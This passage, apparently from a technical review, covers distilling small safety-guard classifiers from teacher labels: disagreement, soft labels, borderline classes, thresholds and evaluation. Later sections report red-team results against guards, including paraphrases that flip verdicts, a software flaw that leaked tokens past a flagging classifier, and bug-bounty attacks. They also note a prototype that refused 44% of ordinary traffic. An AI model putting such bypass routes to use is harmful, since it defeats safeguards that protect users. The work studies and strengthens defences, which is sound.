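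Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, distinguish three causes of disagreement in safety labels, each with its own remedy:

- In an operational failure, the annotator misunderstands the task or makes a slip, for instance by judging the whole conversation instead of the reply. The remedy is better instructions and quality control.
- Policy ambiguity means that the wording allows several readings. A ban on "offensive language" doesn't settle whether a teacher may quote it. The remedy is a clearer rule.
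- Value pluralism means that people understand the rule but differ over what counts as harm. Clearer wording can't settle that by itself, because someone has to choose between the views.

The second and third causes often overlap, since clarifying a rule may require choosing between values. The vote count doesn't identify the cause, so the audit has to come before the choice of treatment. The table lists the main alternatives to discarding an example.

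| Treatment | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the majority label | Nothing further | Many wrong labels where the teacher is close to guessing |
| Use a soft label | Several votes, or the teacher's probabilities | The numbers may not match the chance that the label is right |
| Weight by confidence | A confidence score for each example | Confident mistakes get the most weight |
| Add a third label | Enough examples of it, and a rule for acting on it | The operator still has to decide what to block |
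| Ask people | Reviewers who know the policy | The reviewers may disagree too |
| Clarify the policy | Authority to change the rules, and money to relabel | A rule that is easy to apply but wrong |

### Majority labels and soft labels

Keeping the majority label takes the least work and is often good enough, but this can vary by category. In the pool with independent judgments, a 3–2 majority is right 85% of the time, so those examples help the student. In the invented account category, it would be right only 57% of the time, and adding thousands of these labels would probably do harm.

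A soft label avoids committing to one class. *Machine Understanding of Scientific Language* (2025) describes two simple ways to compute one from votes. The first divides each label's votes by the total. The second applies the exponential function to the vote counts first, so that h votes for "harmful" and s votes for "harmless" give

p = eʰ / (eʰ + eˢ).

The two methods give quite different targets, and neither necessarily equals the chance that the majority is right. The last column shows that chance for five independent judgments, assuming each is right 85% of the time and half the examples are harmful.

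| Vote | Share of votes | Exponential method | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.9998 |
| 4–1 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| 3–2 | 0.60 | 0.73 | 0.85 |

Using plain vote shares as training targets would make the student too unsure about most of these examples. When the judgments share errors, unanimous votes would make the student too confident, because a label that is wrong one time in eight still gets a target of 1. A developer with audited labels can replace the vote share with the measured accuracy at each level of agreement.

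When the votes come from people, the developer may want to use the plain vote share as the training target. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) uses a hate-speech dataset in which three crowdworkers labelled each post as hate speech, offensive or normal. Two votes for hate speech and one for offensive become probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33. With so few votes, a single mistaken click changes the target considerably. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) therefore uses only examples with at least four annotators, citing an estimate that two random slips on one example might be 100 times less likely than one.

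A related method trains on one randomly chosen vote at a time. In *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026), students trained this way matched the spread of annotators' views about as well as students trained on soft labels, and much better than students trained on majority labels. Results worsened the longer training kept the same vote, so the vote should be resampled often. These scores measure how well a student reproduces disagreement, not how well it blocks the right messages, and hard labels worked better in HarmAug.

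### Weighting examples by the teacher's confidence

Weighting keeps a doubtful example but reduces its influence on training. *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses this method for Tri-Guard, a 9-billion-parameter guard that checks an AI agent's plan before the agent acts. Tri-Guard explains its assessment and then decides to proceed, revise the plan, or refuse. The teacher, GPT-5.4, wrote the explanations and decisions for the training data. The researchers already had a reference decision for each example, based on the task and the tools the agent had used, and dropped any teacher answer that contradicted it.

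They then scored each remaining answer by the average log-probability of its n tokens,

c = (log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log pₙ) / n,

where each p is the probability that the teacher gave to the token it wrote. An answer whose tokens all had a probability of 0.9 scores −0.11, and one whose tokens all had a probability of 0.6 scores −0.51. The researchers converted these scores into weights between a fixed minimum and maximum. If wᵢ is the weight of example i and ℓᵢ its ordinary loss, training minimises

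L = Σ wᵢℓᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

except that the real calculation sums over tokens, so longer answers count for more.

This score is a flawed measure of label quality because most tokens belong to the explanation, so unusual wording there lowers the weight even if the teacher was sure of its decision. A developer who only needs a class label can use the label's probability instead. With either score, confident mistakes keep their full influence, while correctly labelled borderline cases lose some of theirs. Filtering has the same selection effect in a stronger form.

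Tri-Guard did help agents complete more ordinary tasks under attack than its base model did. Inside the same agent system, the share completed rose from about 26% to between 65% and 73%, depending on the type of attack, although somewhat more attacks also succeeded. Sun and colleagues didn't train a version without the weights, so it is unknown how much the weighting contributed.

### Qwen3Guard's "controversial" label

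Developers can keep disputed examples in the student's training data and mark them with a third label. *Towards Consistent Detection of Cognitive Distortions* (2025), for instance, accepts a label for an unhelpful thought pattern only if it appears in at least four of five runs of a language model, and puts the other texts into categories for ambiguous cases.

The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* defines "controversial" content as content whose harmfulness depends on context or is open to disagreement between applications. Few examples in the original data fitted this description, so the Qwen team used disagreement between trained models to find more:

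1. Split the training data into two halves, A and B.
2. Train two models on A, with different proportions of safe and unsafe examples, so that one labels strictly and the other loosely.
3. Have both models label B, and mark an example "controversial" if they conflict.
4. Swap the halves and repeat.

The method works because the class balance shifts a model's decision boundary. The team found that doubling the share of safe examples made a model more permissive. But in describing step 2, the team assigns the extra safe examples to the strict model. This contradicts the finding, so one of the two statements is presumably a mistake.

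An operator can treat "controversial" as unsafe (strict mode) or safe (loose mode). The choice greatly affects the 8-billion-parameter model's F1 for English prompts.

| Benchmark | Strict mode | Loose mode |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.688 | 0.813 |
| ToxicChat | 0.689 | 0.828 |
| Aegis | 0.914 | 0.760 |
| Average of all seven prompt benchmarks | 0.862 | 0.863 |

Switching the same model from loose to strict mode lowers its score on OpenAI Moderation from 0.813 to 0.688 and raises it on Aegis from 0.760 to 0.914, because the two benchmarks use different thresholds for what counts as unsafe. The Qwen team suggests that some benchmark developers let borderline prompts through and rely on the assistant to reply safely, while others want to block them at the start. Scores on replies differ much less between modes, by at most 6 points for this model.

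The headline average of 0.900 comes from choosing the better mode for each benchmark. Without the third label, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.858 over the seven prompt benchmarks. With the label, it averaged 0.856 in strict mode, 0.851 in loose mode, and 0.894 with the better mode for each benchmark. The label therefore brings no gain on average to an operator who picks a mode without knowing which one fits the local policy. It helps an operator who does know, and a small set of human-labelled examples from the product can show which mode fits.

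### DT-Guard's "borderline" label

DT-Guard, a guard with 4 billion parameters, gets its third label directly from split votes. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *DT-Guard*, describe how a team at Ant Group collected 1,918,565 labelled prompts and replies from existing safety data. GLM-5.1, a large language model, gave each one an intent (normal, risky or attack), a risk category and a safety label, along with written reasoning. If its safety label matched the original, the example stayed. If not, GLM-5.1 judged the example three more times:

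- If all three judgments supported a new label, experts checked the change. They kept the example if they agreed and removed it if they didn't.
- If the judgments split two to one, the example became "borderline".

This left 1,121,574 examples, or 58.5% of the original data. The team then balanced the labels and categories, which reduced the set to 811,897 examples, of which 44,763 (5.5%) were borderline. The only removals mentioned before balancing are label changes that experts rejected. Those can hardly account for the nearly 800,000 examples lost by that point, so other filters were probably involved.

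Three votes are also a rough test of whether a case is borderline. If the model gives one verdict with probability q and the other with probability 1 − q, the chance of a split is

1 − q³ − (1 − q)³ = 3q(1 − q).

If each of three independent votes has probability q of choosing a given label, the votes will split 27% of the time at q = 0.9, so many fairly clear examples will get the borderline label. At q = 0.5 they will split 75% of the time, so a quarter of the evenly balanced examples will look unanimous. If GLM-5.1's first label repeats an error in the original data, the example never reaches the vote.

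Training had three stages. First, the student, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, learned to output the intent, category and safety label. All the borderline examples and half of the others also included the written reasoning, although the finished guard outputs only labels. Next, the team sampled three answers from the student for each training example and trained it further on the examples it got wrong all three times. The last stage used the examples it got right once or twice. The team paired the student's right and wrong answers and applied direct preference optimisation, which makes a model more likely to give a preferred answer than a rejected one.

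A student may fail an example three times because the label is wrong, in which case the extra training in the second stage would reinforce the error. The table gives F1 averaged over ten benchmarks for prompts and seven for replies.

| Version | Prompts | Replies | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage, safety and category labels only | 0.855 | 0.847 | 0.851 |
| With intent labels | 0.863 | 0.848 | 0.856 |
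| With intent labels, and reasoning on every example | 0.831 | 0.824 | 0.828 |
| With intent labels, and reasoning on half the examples | 0.840 | 0.839 | 0.840 |
| With intent labels, and reasoning on all borderline examples and half the others | 0.859 | 0.860 | 0.860 |
| After the second stage | 0.865 | 0.863 | 0.864 |
| After the third stage | 0.886 | 0.870 | 0.878 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B, as tested by Liu and colleagues | 0.852 | 0.863 | 0.858 |

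The DT-Guard ablations separate the effects of intent labels, reasoning and the later training stages, but not the effect of the voting filter, because every version in the table used data that had already gone through the vote. No version was trained on the original labels, on data without the borderline examples, or on majority labels for the split votes. The closest evidence is that reasoning helped more when it covered all the borderline examples than when it covered a random half of the data. This suggests that the vote picked out a useful group of examples, but it doesn't show that relabelling them was better than dropping them.

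The lead over Qwen3Guard is also uncertain. Liu and colleagues say they used each competitor's best setting on each benchmark, but they report scores of only 0.617 on ToxicChat and 0.685 on OpenAI Moderation for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard. Both are lower than even the Qwen team's strict-mode scores. With the Qwen team's loose-mode scores on these two benchmarks, Qwen3Guard's prompt average would rise to 0.885, almost equal to DT-Guard's 0.886, and DT-Guard's overall lead would shrink from 0.020 to about 0.004. The two teams may have tested the model differently, but most of DT-Guard's apparent advantage could come from the choice of mode.

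### Human review and clearer rules

At the earlier price of 8.3 cents per label, one human label for each of the 16,256 rejects would cost about $1,350. Many projects could afford that, but one person's label may not settle a case on which careful readers disagree. Nakamura and colleagues propose a more economical procedure. People first apply the rules to a small random sample and fix the obvious ambiguities. They then read further borderline cases, identified by disagreement between several models, before the models label the whole collection.

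Cases chosen for disagreement are useful for finding unclear rules, but they can't be used to estimate purity because they aren't a random sample. Another problem arises when a model is tested on cases it helped select. *WhoSaidIt* (2026) used Claude 3.7 Sonnet to find questionable labels, had people relabel those texts, and later tested Claude on the result. The first annotators didn't see Claude's answers, but its errors had still influenced which texts were in the test.

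Clarifying the policy can resolve many cases at once. For the sister's email, the developer could add that permission counts only if it is current, which would make the request count as harmful, and then relabel every prompt about shared accounts. Nakamura and colleagues found that clarifying an underspecified set of rules increased agreement among people and between people and models. But a rule can produce agreement and still be a bad one. Flagging every mention of someone else's account would be very easy to do consistently, but it would block many people who have permission.

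Oesterling and colleagues fit a simple classifier to each annotator's labels to locate the unclear rules. They compiled 483 safety-related concepts, such as "ammunition", and marked about ten in each text. Each classifier then learned which concepts led its annotator to answer "unsafe". If a concept has a large weight for one judge and none for another, the policy may be unclear about it. The classifiers predicted language-model judges' labels with more than 80% accuracy. By design, they cannot treat a concept as making a text safer, so they can account for an exception such as "with the owner's permission" only through an opposite concept, "without permission".

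### When people disagree about the norm

Many researchers object to treating disagreement as a defect in the data. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, groups 21 of them under the theme of majority voting as a site of discrimination. Suppose two of three annotators find a post merely offensive, and the third, who belongs to the group it insults, considers it hate speech. If this pattern recurs, majority voting overrules the same people each time and leaves their view out of the finished dataset. Discarding the examples with split votes also leaves it out.

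One option is to keep each annotator's judgments separate. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* includes a classifier with a shared language model and a separate output for each of 106 annotators. An operator could then decide openly how to combine the outputs. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) suggests using social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences, which offers many alternatives to a simple majority vote.

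This argument applies less directly to synthetic data. A 3–2 split among five judgments from one teacher doesn't mean that 40% of people hold the minority view. A panel of models can identify texts that people are likely to dispute, as Nakamura and colleagues found, but learning who disagrees and why still requires asking people.

A blocker must still decide whether each message reaches the assistant, so the operator has to set a cut-off that turns a probability such as 0.6 into a yes or no. If the training data preserves disagreement, the operator can choose the cut-off later and change it without labelling everything again. Preserving disagreement also allows responses other than blocking, such as sending the message to a stronger classifier. For the request about the sister's email, the assistant could ask whether the sister knows.

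## Training the small model and testing it against independent labels

Each disputed example that stays in the training set has a hard or soft label. As before, p is the label's probability of "harmful" and q is the student's estimate, and training lowers the cross-entropy between them, averaged over all the examples. The student computes q from a raw score, and the slope of one example's loss with respect to that score is q − p. If q is 0.6, a hard label of 1 pushes the score up with a strength of 0.4, and a soft label of 0.7 with a strength of 0.1. Labels that contradict a confident student push hardest, so at q = 0.02 a hard "harmful" label pushes with a strength of 0.98, whether or not the label is right. A guard that names the violated categories has a separate output and loss for each category.

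In HarmAug, Lee and colleagues combined both kinds of label. Their loss is

(1 − λ) · KL(p‖q) + λ · (cross-entropy with the hard label c),

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 and KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's. This divergence differs from the cross-entropy only by a term that the student can't change. The mixture therefore trains the student in the same way as a single target of (1 − λ)p + λc. If the teacher's probability is 0.7, the hard label is "harmful" and λ is 0.5, the target is 0.85. On the synthetic prompts, c was the teacher's own verdict, so the mixture only made the teacher's view more confident. With labels from another source, c can contradict the teacher. A "harmless" label in the same example would give a target of 0.35.

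Soft labels have brought little gain in accuracy. Hard labels worked best in HarmAug, and *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that its probe performed similarly with either kind. In *Quality and Agreement in Multilabel Emotion Annotation* (2026), hard labels gave the highest F1, while soft labels gave probabilities closer to the annotators' votes. Soft labels are therefore most useful to a developer who needs the student's probabilities themselves, for instance to decide which messages to send to a second classifier.

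Response guards that can stop a reply midway need a different loss. The output classifier built by Sharma and colleagues predicts after every token whether the whole reply will be harmful, and its training loss sums the cross-entropy over these predictions. If two replies share a harmless opening and only one turns harmful, this loss pushes the prediction for the opening towards 0.5. The probe in *Constitutional Classifiers++* avoids this because its loss gives most weight to the tokens it scores highest. Scoring the opening of a harmful reply as harmless then adds almost nothing to the loss, while a confident false alarm anywhere in a harmless reply adds a lot.

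### Class weighting

When a category is rare, a student can reach a low average loss by almost never predicting it. Class weighting multiplies the loss on the rare category's positive examples by a number w:

L = −[w · p log q + (1 − p) log(1 − q)].

Da Cruz Filho and colleagues set w to the square root of the number of negative examples per positive one, with a maximum of 12. Self-harm, their rarest category, had about 1,300 positives among 97,000 prompts, or 74 negatives per positive, so its w is about 8.6.

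Weighting also inflates the student's probabilities. If texts of some kind are harmful with probability p, the weighted loss is lowest at

q = wp / (wp + 1 − p).

With w = 8.6, the weighted student should output 0.5 for a text that has a 10.4% chance of belonging to the category. If both students learned their targets exactly, the weighted student with a threshold of 0.5 would flag the same texts as the unweighted student with a threshold of 0.104.

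Medical statisticians have studied the same problem in models that predict rare outcomes. In *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022), van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues ran simulations in which they rebalanced the data by adding or removing cases. According to *Tipping the Balance* (2026), the rebalanced models strongly overestimated the probability of the rare outcome, and moving the threshold of a model trained on the original data would have caught as many cases. However, *The Hidden Cost of Resampling* (2026) found that class weighting barely changed the accuracy of the probabilities in models built from decision trees. It recommends using held-out data to correct the probabilities before setting a threshold.

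### The decision threshold

The student's decision threshold is the score above which the system flags a message. It is separate from the agreement threshold, which is the minimum agreement an example needs to enter the training set. An operator can change the decision threshold at any time, but changing the agreement threshold means training a new student. A student trained on examples with at least 0.8 agreement might run with a decision threshold of 0.3 or 0.97.

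A practical way to choose the threshold is to fix an acceptable false-positive rate, run the student on harmless messages, and find the score that only that share of them exceeds. Sharma and colleagues tried combinations of thresholds for their prompt and response classifiers, and chose the one that caught the most jailbreaks within three limits. It could add no more than 0.5 percentage points to refusals on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot use. The other limits were 5% on single-turn WildChat prompts and 5 added percentage points on OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful.

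A safety classifier that does well at the default threshold of 0.5 can do badly at a stricter one. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning's Razor*, fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on safety data. When it reasoned before answering, it caught 76.9% of harmful texts on average across nine tests, but flagged 15.3% of harmless ones. With the threshold raised to limit false positives to 1%, it caught only 13.8% of harmful texts. Without reasoning, it caught 40.0% at the same limit. Reasoning pushed most scores close to 0 or 1, even when the verdict was wrong, so no threshold could separate the false flags from the correct ones.

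Errors in the test labels may account for part of this drop. If 2% of the texts labelled harmless are actually harmful, a perfect classifier will give them high scores. To keep the measured false-positive rate under 1%, the threshold would have to be higher than the scores of about half of those texts, and the classifier would then miss many correctly labelled harmful texts with similar scores. Testing at such a low false-positive rate therefore requires unusually accurate labels.

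### Imitation and correctness

If the teacher also labeled the test set, which would be cheap, the score would measure how closely the student copies the teacher. Suppose the teacher is right 85% of the time. A student that copied it perfectly would score 100%, while one that applied the policy correctly to every message would score only 85%.

Intermediate scores are just as hard to interpret. Suppose a student agrees with this teacher on 90% of messages. The student's accuracy could be anywhere from 75%, if the teacher is right in every disagreement, to 95%, if the student is. Finding where the student falls in that range requires labels from another source.

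*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured both kinds of agreement for a LinkedIn system that grades search results from 0 to 4. The teacher, OpenAI's o3, graded 312,000 examples to train a student with 8 billion parameters. The student costs 92 times less to run than the teacher, and at least 154 times less than paying people to grade. These are the results for people search, measured by a version of Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

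| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| Student and teacher | 0.81 |
| Student and human experts | 0.73 |
| Teacher and human experts | 0.77 |
| Human experts with each other | 0.83 |

The student would have scored almost as well as the human experts if it had been tested only against the teacher's labels. Le and colleagues also used the student's grades to train an even smaller model for live search. That model's reported kappa of 0.767 measures its agreement with the student, so it can't show how much accuracy was lost in the second round of distillation.

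Even the human labels in this project weren't fully independent. When the teacher disagreed with a human grade, experts reviewed the grade and corrected it if they thought it was wrong. One round of corrections raised the teacher's kappa from 0.67 to 0.71. Even if all the corrections were right, reviewing only the disputed grades leaves in place any mistakes that the teacher and the humans share. To detect those, experts would also need to review a random sample of the undisputed grades.

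### Small guards for ordinary processors

In August 2026, da Cruz Filho and colleagues published the fullest account of this process for small safety classifiers that run without a graphics processor. They collected about 97,000 prompts from 24 public datasets. Llama Guard 3 8B labelled them all in about eight hours, marking each prompt once as safe or as violating one or more of seven categories. The researchers did not use voting to choose labels or filter prompts by label agreement.

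The researchers corrected two kinds of error that they could identify from a prompt's source. The teacher often failed to flag personal information, so they added that category to all 1,711 prompts from a dataset of synthetic personal data. It also labelled some prompts safe in two collections where every prompt is harmful. For those prompts, they tried the label from a smaller Llama Guard first, then the source's own label, and dropped the prompt if neither resolved the error. They relabelled about 150 prompts this way and removed 90.

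The students ranged from a classifier that counts words and short strings of letters to a Qwen2.5 model with 0.5 billion parameters. The test set had 6,361 prompts, and the teacher labelled none of them. It contained 5,761 harmful prompts from published benchmarks and 600 harmless ones, many chosen because they look harmful. All models used a decision threshold of 0.5. The F1 scores below are averages over the seven categories, with 95% intervals in brackets.

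| Model | Parameters | F1, reference prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B (teacher) | 8 billion | 0.556 (0.524–0.586) | 0.588 (0.566–0.610) | 4.8% (3.2–6.5%) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 1 billion | 0.545 (0.512–0.575) | 0.598 (0.575–0.618) | 11.5% (9.0–14.0%) |
| Qwen2.5 | 0.5 billion | 0.503 (0.472–0.535) | 0.568 (0.545–0.590) | 3.8% (2.3–5.3%) |
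| DistilBERT | 66 million | 0.500 (0.468–0.529) | 0.618 (0.594–0.641) | 10.3% (8.0–12.8%) |
| MiniLM | 22 million | 0.499 (0.468–0.527) | 0.596 (0.572–0.618) | 20.7% (17.5–23.8%) |
| BiLSTM | 4 million | 0.439 (0.409–0.468) | 0.477 (0.452–0.502) | 20.3% (17.2–24.0%) |
| TextCNN | 4 million | 0.451 (0.420–0.479) | 0.502 (0.477–0.526) | 20.8% (17.7–24.5%) |
| Word counts | – | 0.529 (0.499–0.553) | 0.533 (0.509–0.555) | 25.2% (21.7–28.5%) |

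On the simpler question of whether to block a prompt, the Qwen student caught 70.8% of harmful prompts and the teacher caught 73.6%. With 5,761 harmful prompts, each figure has a margin of error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the teacher probably catches slightly more at this threshold. DistilBERT caught 77.1%, but with more than twice the teacher's false-positive rate. Because every model ran at the same threshold instead of the same false-positive rate, these figures don't show which model best separates harmful from harmless prompts.

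The word-count classifier scored higher than every other student on the reference prompts. Those prompts are all harmful, so a classifier that reacts to alarming words isn't penalized for false alarms. The word-count classifier flagged one in four of the harmless prompts.

The Qwen student had a lower false-positive rate than the teacher, with 23 false alarms against 29, but this is weak evidence of an improvement because the intervals overlap. The harmless test prompts also came from the same datasets as some of the training data, which may have given the students an advantage. The Qwen student's lead over the smaller Llama Guard is much clearer.

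All the models did badly on harmful advice. The researchers attribute this to the definition of the category, because models of very different sizes failed alike. But the students learned from the teacher's labels, so they would have copied its mistakes about advice whatever caused them. The test labels are also uncertain, because the researchers converted each benchmark's categories into their own seven and didn't check the result against human judgment.

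They then changed one part of the method at a time, using TextCNN because it was the cheapest neural student to train.

| Version | F1, reference prompts | F1, adversarial prompts | Harmful prompts caught | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.422 | 0.534 | 48.7% | 16.7% |
| Without class weighting | 0.251 | 0.391 | 26.0% | 9.0% |
| Without label corrections | 0.443 | 0.521 | 47.8% | 17.3% |
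| With extra data under non-commercial licences | 0.427 | 0.528 | 50.0% | 19.3% |

Removing class weighting lowered F1 on the reference prompts by 0.171, far more than any other change. But the student also flagged about half as many harmless prompts, and raising the decision threshold would also reduce that number. Weighting mattered a great deal at the fixed threshold of 0.5, but an unweighted student might have done as well with a lower threshold, which the researchers didn't test.

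The label corrections made no clear difference. They changed fewer than 3% of the training labels, and each version had only one training run. TextCNN scored 0.451 on the reference prompts in the main comparison and 0.422 or 0.427 here, depending on the training data. Retraining alone may well shift the score by more than the 0.021 that separates the corrected and uncorrected versions. These results don't show how cleaner labels would affect a larger student.

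The researchers stored the Qwen student's weights at lower precision so that it could run on an ordinary processor. This reduced its F1 on the reference prompts from 0.503 to 0.467, so a developer should test the compressed model they plan to deploy.

### False alarms when harmful messages are rare

In the same study, 99.4% of the prompts that the Qwen student flagged were harmful. That figure depends on the test set, where nine in ten prompts were harmful. In live traffic, almost all messages are harmless, so even a small false-positive rate produces many wrong flags.

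Let π be the share of messages that are harmful, r the share of those that the guard catches, and f its false-positive rate. The share of flags that are correct is

πr / (πr + (1 − π)f).

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.05% of ChatGPT messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts or intent, a real example of a rare category. Those messages call for help more than for blocking, but the arithmetic is the same. The table shows the expected results for a million messages if a guard catches 80% of its targets and has a 1% false-positive rate.

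| Share of messages in the target category | Targets flagged | Other messages flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, as in a balanced test set | 400,000 | 5,000 | 98.8% |
| 2.7%, as in the social-media sample | 21,600 | 9,730 | 68.9% |
| 0.05%, as in OpenAI's estimate | 400 | 9,995 | 3.8% |

In the last row, about 25 ordinary messages trigger a flag for every real case. For half the flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.04%. This is one reason to pass flagged messages to a better classifier or a person instead of blocking them automatically.

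Very low rates also take many test messages to measure. By the 3/n rule used earlier for unanimous labels, showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless messages with no false alarms.

### Real traffic, rewordings and human attackers

Synthetic test messages from the same generator as the training data tend to repeat the same patterns, so a good score on them is weak evidence of how the guard will perform with real users. The most direct check is a shadow deployment, in which the guard scores live messages without blocking any. In a month-long test, the final system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* flagged 0.05% of traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. When harmful messages are very rare, the false-positive rate can't be much higher than the share of traffic flagged, so developers can estimate an upper limit without labeling every message.

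An average error rate over all traffic can hide a higher rate on messages close to the policy's boundary. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on chemistry questions than on general traffic. A developer should therefore also collect harmless messages about the subjects the policy covers and measure the classifier's error rate on them separately.

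Rewording a text without changing its meaning tests whether the student has learned the rule or only some phrases. Pinneri and Louizos describe a guard model that scored "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" as 0.98 safe and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" as 0.41 safe. Across six guard models, they counted how often at least one paraphrase of a reply changed the label. For Llama Guard 3 8B, this happened to 0.25% of the replies it had labeled safe with high confidence, 83% of those with intermediate scores, and 50% of those it had labeled unsafe with high confidence.

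The last two figures are probably based on few replies, and some paraphrases may have changed the meaning, since a small language model both wrote and checked them. Even so, an attacker has a simple way past a guard whose confident "unsafe" verdicts reverse this easily. Training the guards to give all paraphrases of a reply a similar score cut Llama Guard's average reversal rate from 45% to 25%. The gain only partly carried over to unfamiliar styles such as legal jargon and pirate talk, where reversals of confident "safe" verdicts rose from 6.5% to 10%.

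Human attackers look for weaknesses that nobody thought to include in a test set. To test a prototype of Constitutional Classifiers, Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to try to get an assistant to answer ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and offered payments of up to $15,000. An estimated 183 of them actively took part, spending more than 3,000 hours in total. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One attack appeared to succeed, but it exploited a software error that a test of the classifier alone would have missed. The error let through up to 128 tokens after the classifier had flagged a reply.

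The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. A guard can withstand any attack by blocking everything, so its results against attackers mean little without its refusal rate on ordinary traffic. The later version, which raised the refusal rate by only 0.38 percentage points, was a different classifier with a narrower policy. The main evidence of its robustness came from automated attacks. The assistant blocked 95% of them with the guard and 14% without it.

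In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the version that flagged 0.05% of traffic also faced about 1,700 hours of human attacks. In 198,000 attempts, the attackers found one serious vulnerability but no method that worked on all eight target questions. Such a method may still exist, since experts working outside the paid programme had found one for an earlier version, with considerable effort and automated tools.

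### Testing whether a filter helps

To test whether an agreement filter improves the student, a developer can train one student on the filtered data, one on the unfiltered data and one on a random subset of the unfiltered data that is the same size as the filtered set. The developer then compares all three on the gold set and a sample of harmless traffic. The random subset is needed to separate the filter's effect on the quality of the examples from its effect on their number. Sharma and colleagues found that more training data made their classifiers substantially more robust, so a filter could improve the labels and still produce a worse student by removing too many examples.

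For the pool of 100,000 prompts with five judgments each, the experiment would run as follows:

1. Give every prompt its majority label and prepare three training sets: all 100,000 prompts, the 83,744 on which at least four judgments agree, and 83,744 drawn at random.
2. Train the same student on each set with at least five random seeds, drawing a new random subset each time. Use the same number of training steps throughout, so that the largest set doesn't also get more training.
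3. Set each student's decision threshold to give the same false-positive rate, such as 0.5%, on one sample of harmless real messages, and check the rate on another.
4. Compare the share of harmful messages that the students catch in the gold set.

The gold set must include messages on which the teacher's judgments would split. Filtering removes these messages from the training set, and if the developer also removes them from the test, filtering will look more effective than it is.

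If label errors are independent, the earlier exchange rate between noisy and clean labels makes the full pool equivalent to about 89,600 clean examples, the filtered set to 82,900 and the random subset to 75,100. A model trained on the filtered set should therefore do better than one trained on the random subset, but slightly worse than one trained on the full pool. Shared errors, or a filter that removes mostly hard cases, could change that order.

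Variation between training runs can easily hide such small differences. Suppose the student trained on filtered data is compared with the one trained on the random subset over five seeds, and the differences in recall are 1.2, 0.4, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.9 percentage points. The average is 0.74 points, but the 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 1.6, so the result is compatible with no effect. This interval covers only the randomness of training. Resampling the gold set many times and recomputing the difference each time shows how much the result also depends on the choice of test messages.

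The answer may also differ between student models. Hakimi and colleagues compared human labels with GPT-5.2 labels over ten seeds, and the GPT-5.2 labels gave better results with three encoders and slightly worse results with a fourth. Repeating the filter experiment with a second student would show whether the result depends on the choice of student.

The filter may also change the mix of categories. To test whether this affects the results, the developer can draw a fourth training set at random, but with the same number of prompts from each category and class as the filtered set. If the small model does as well with this set as with the filtered one, any advantage over the plain random subset came from the mix, and the developer could get it by rebalancing the data.

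If training on the filtered set works better than training on either random subset but worse than using the full pool, the filter is selecting better labels but discarding too many examples, and the developer should lower the agreement threshold. If the filtered set works no better than the random subsets, the developer can drop the filter and keep the majority labels.
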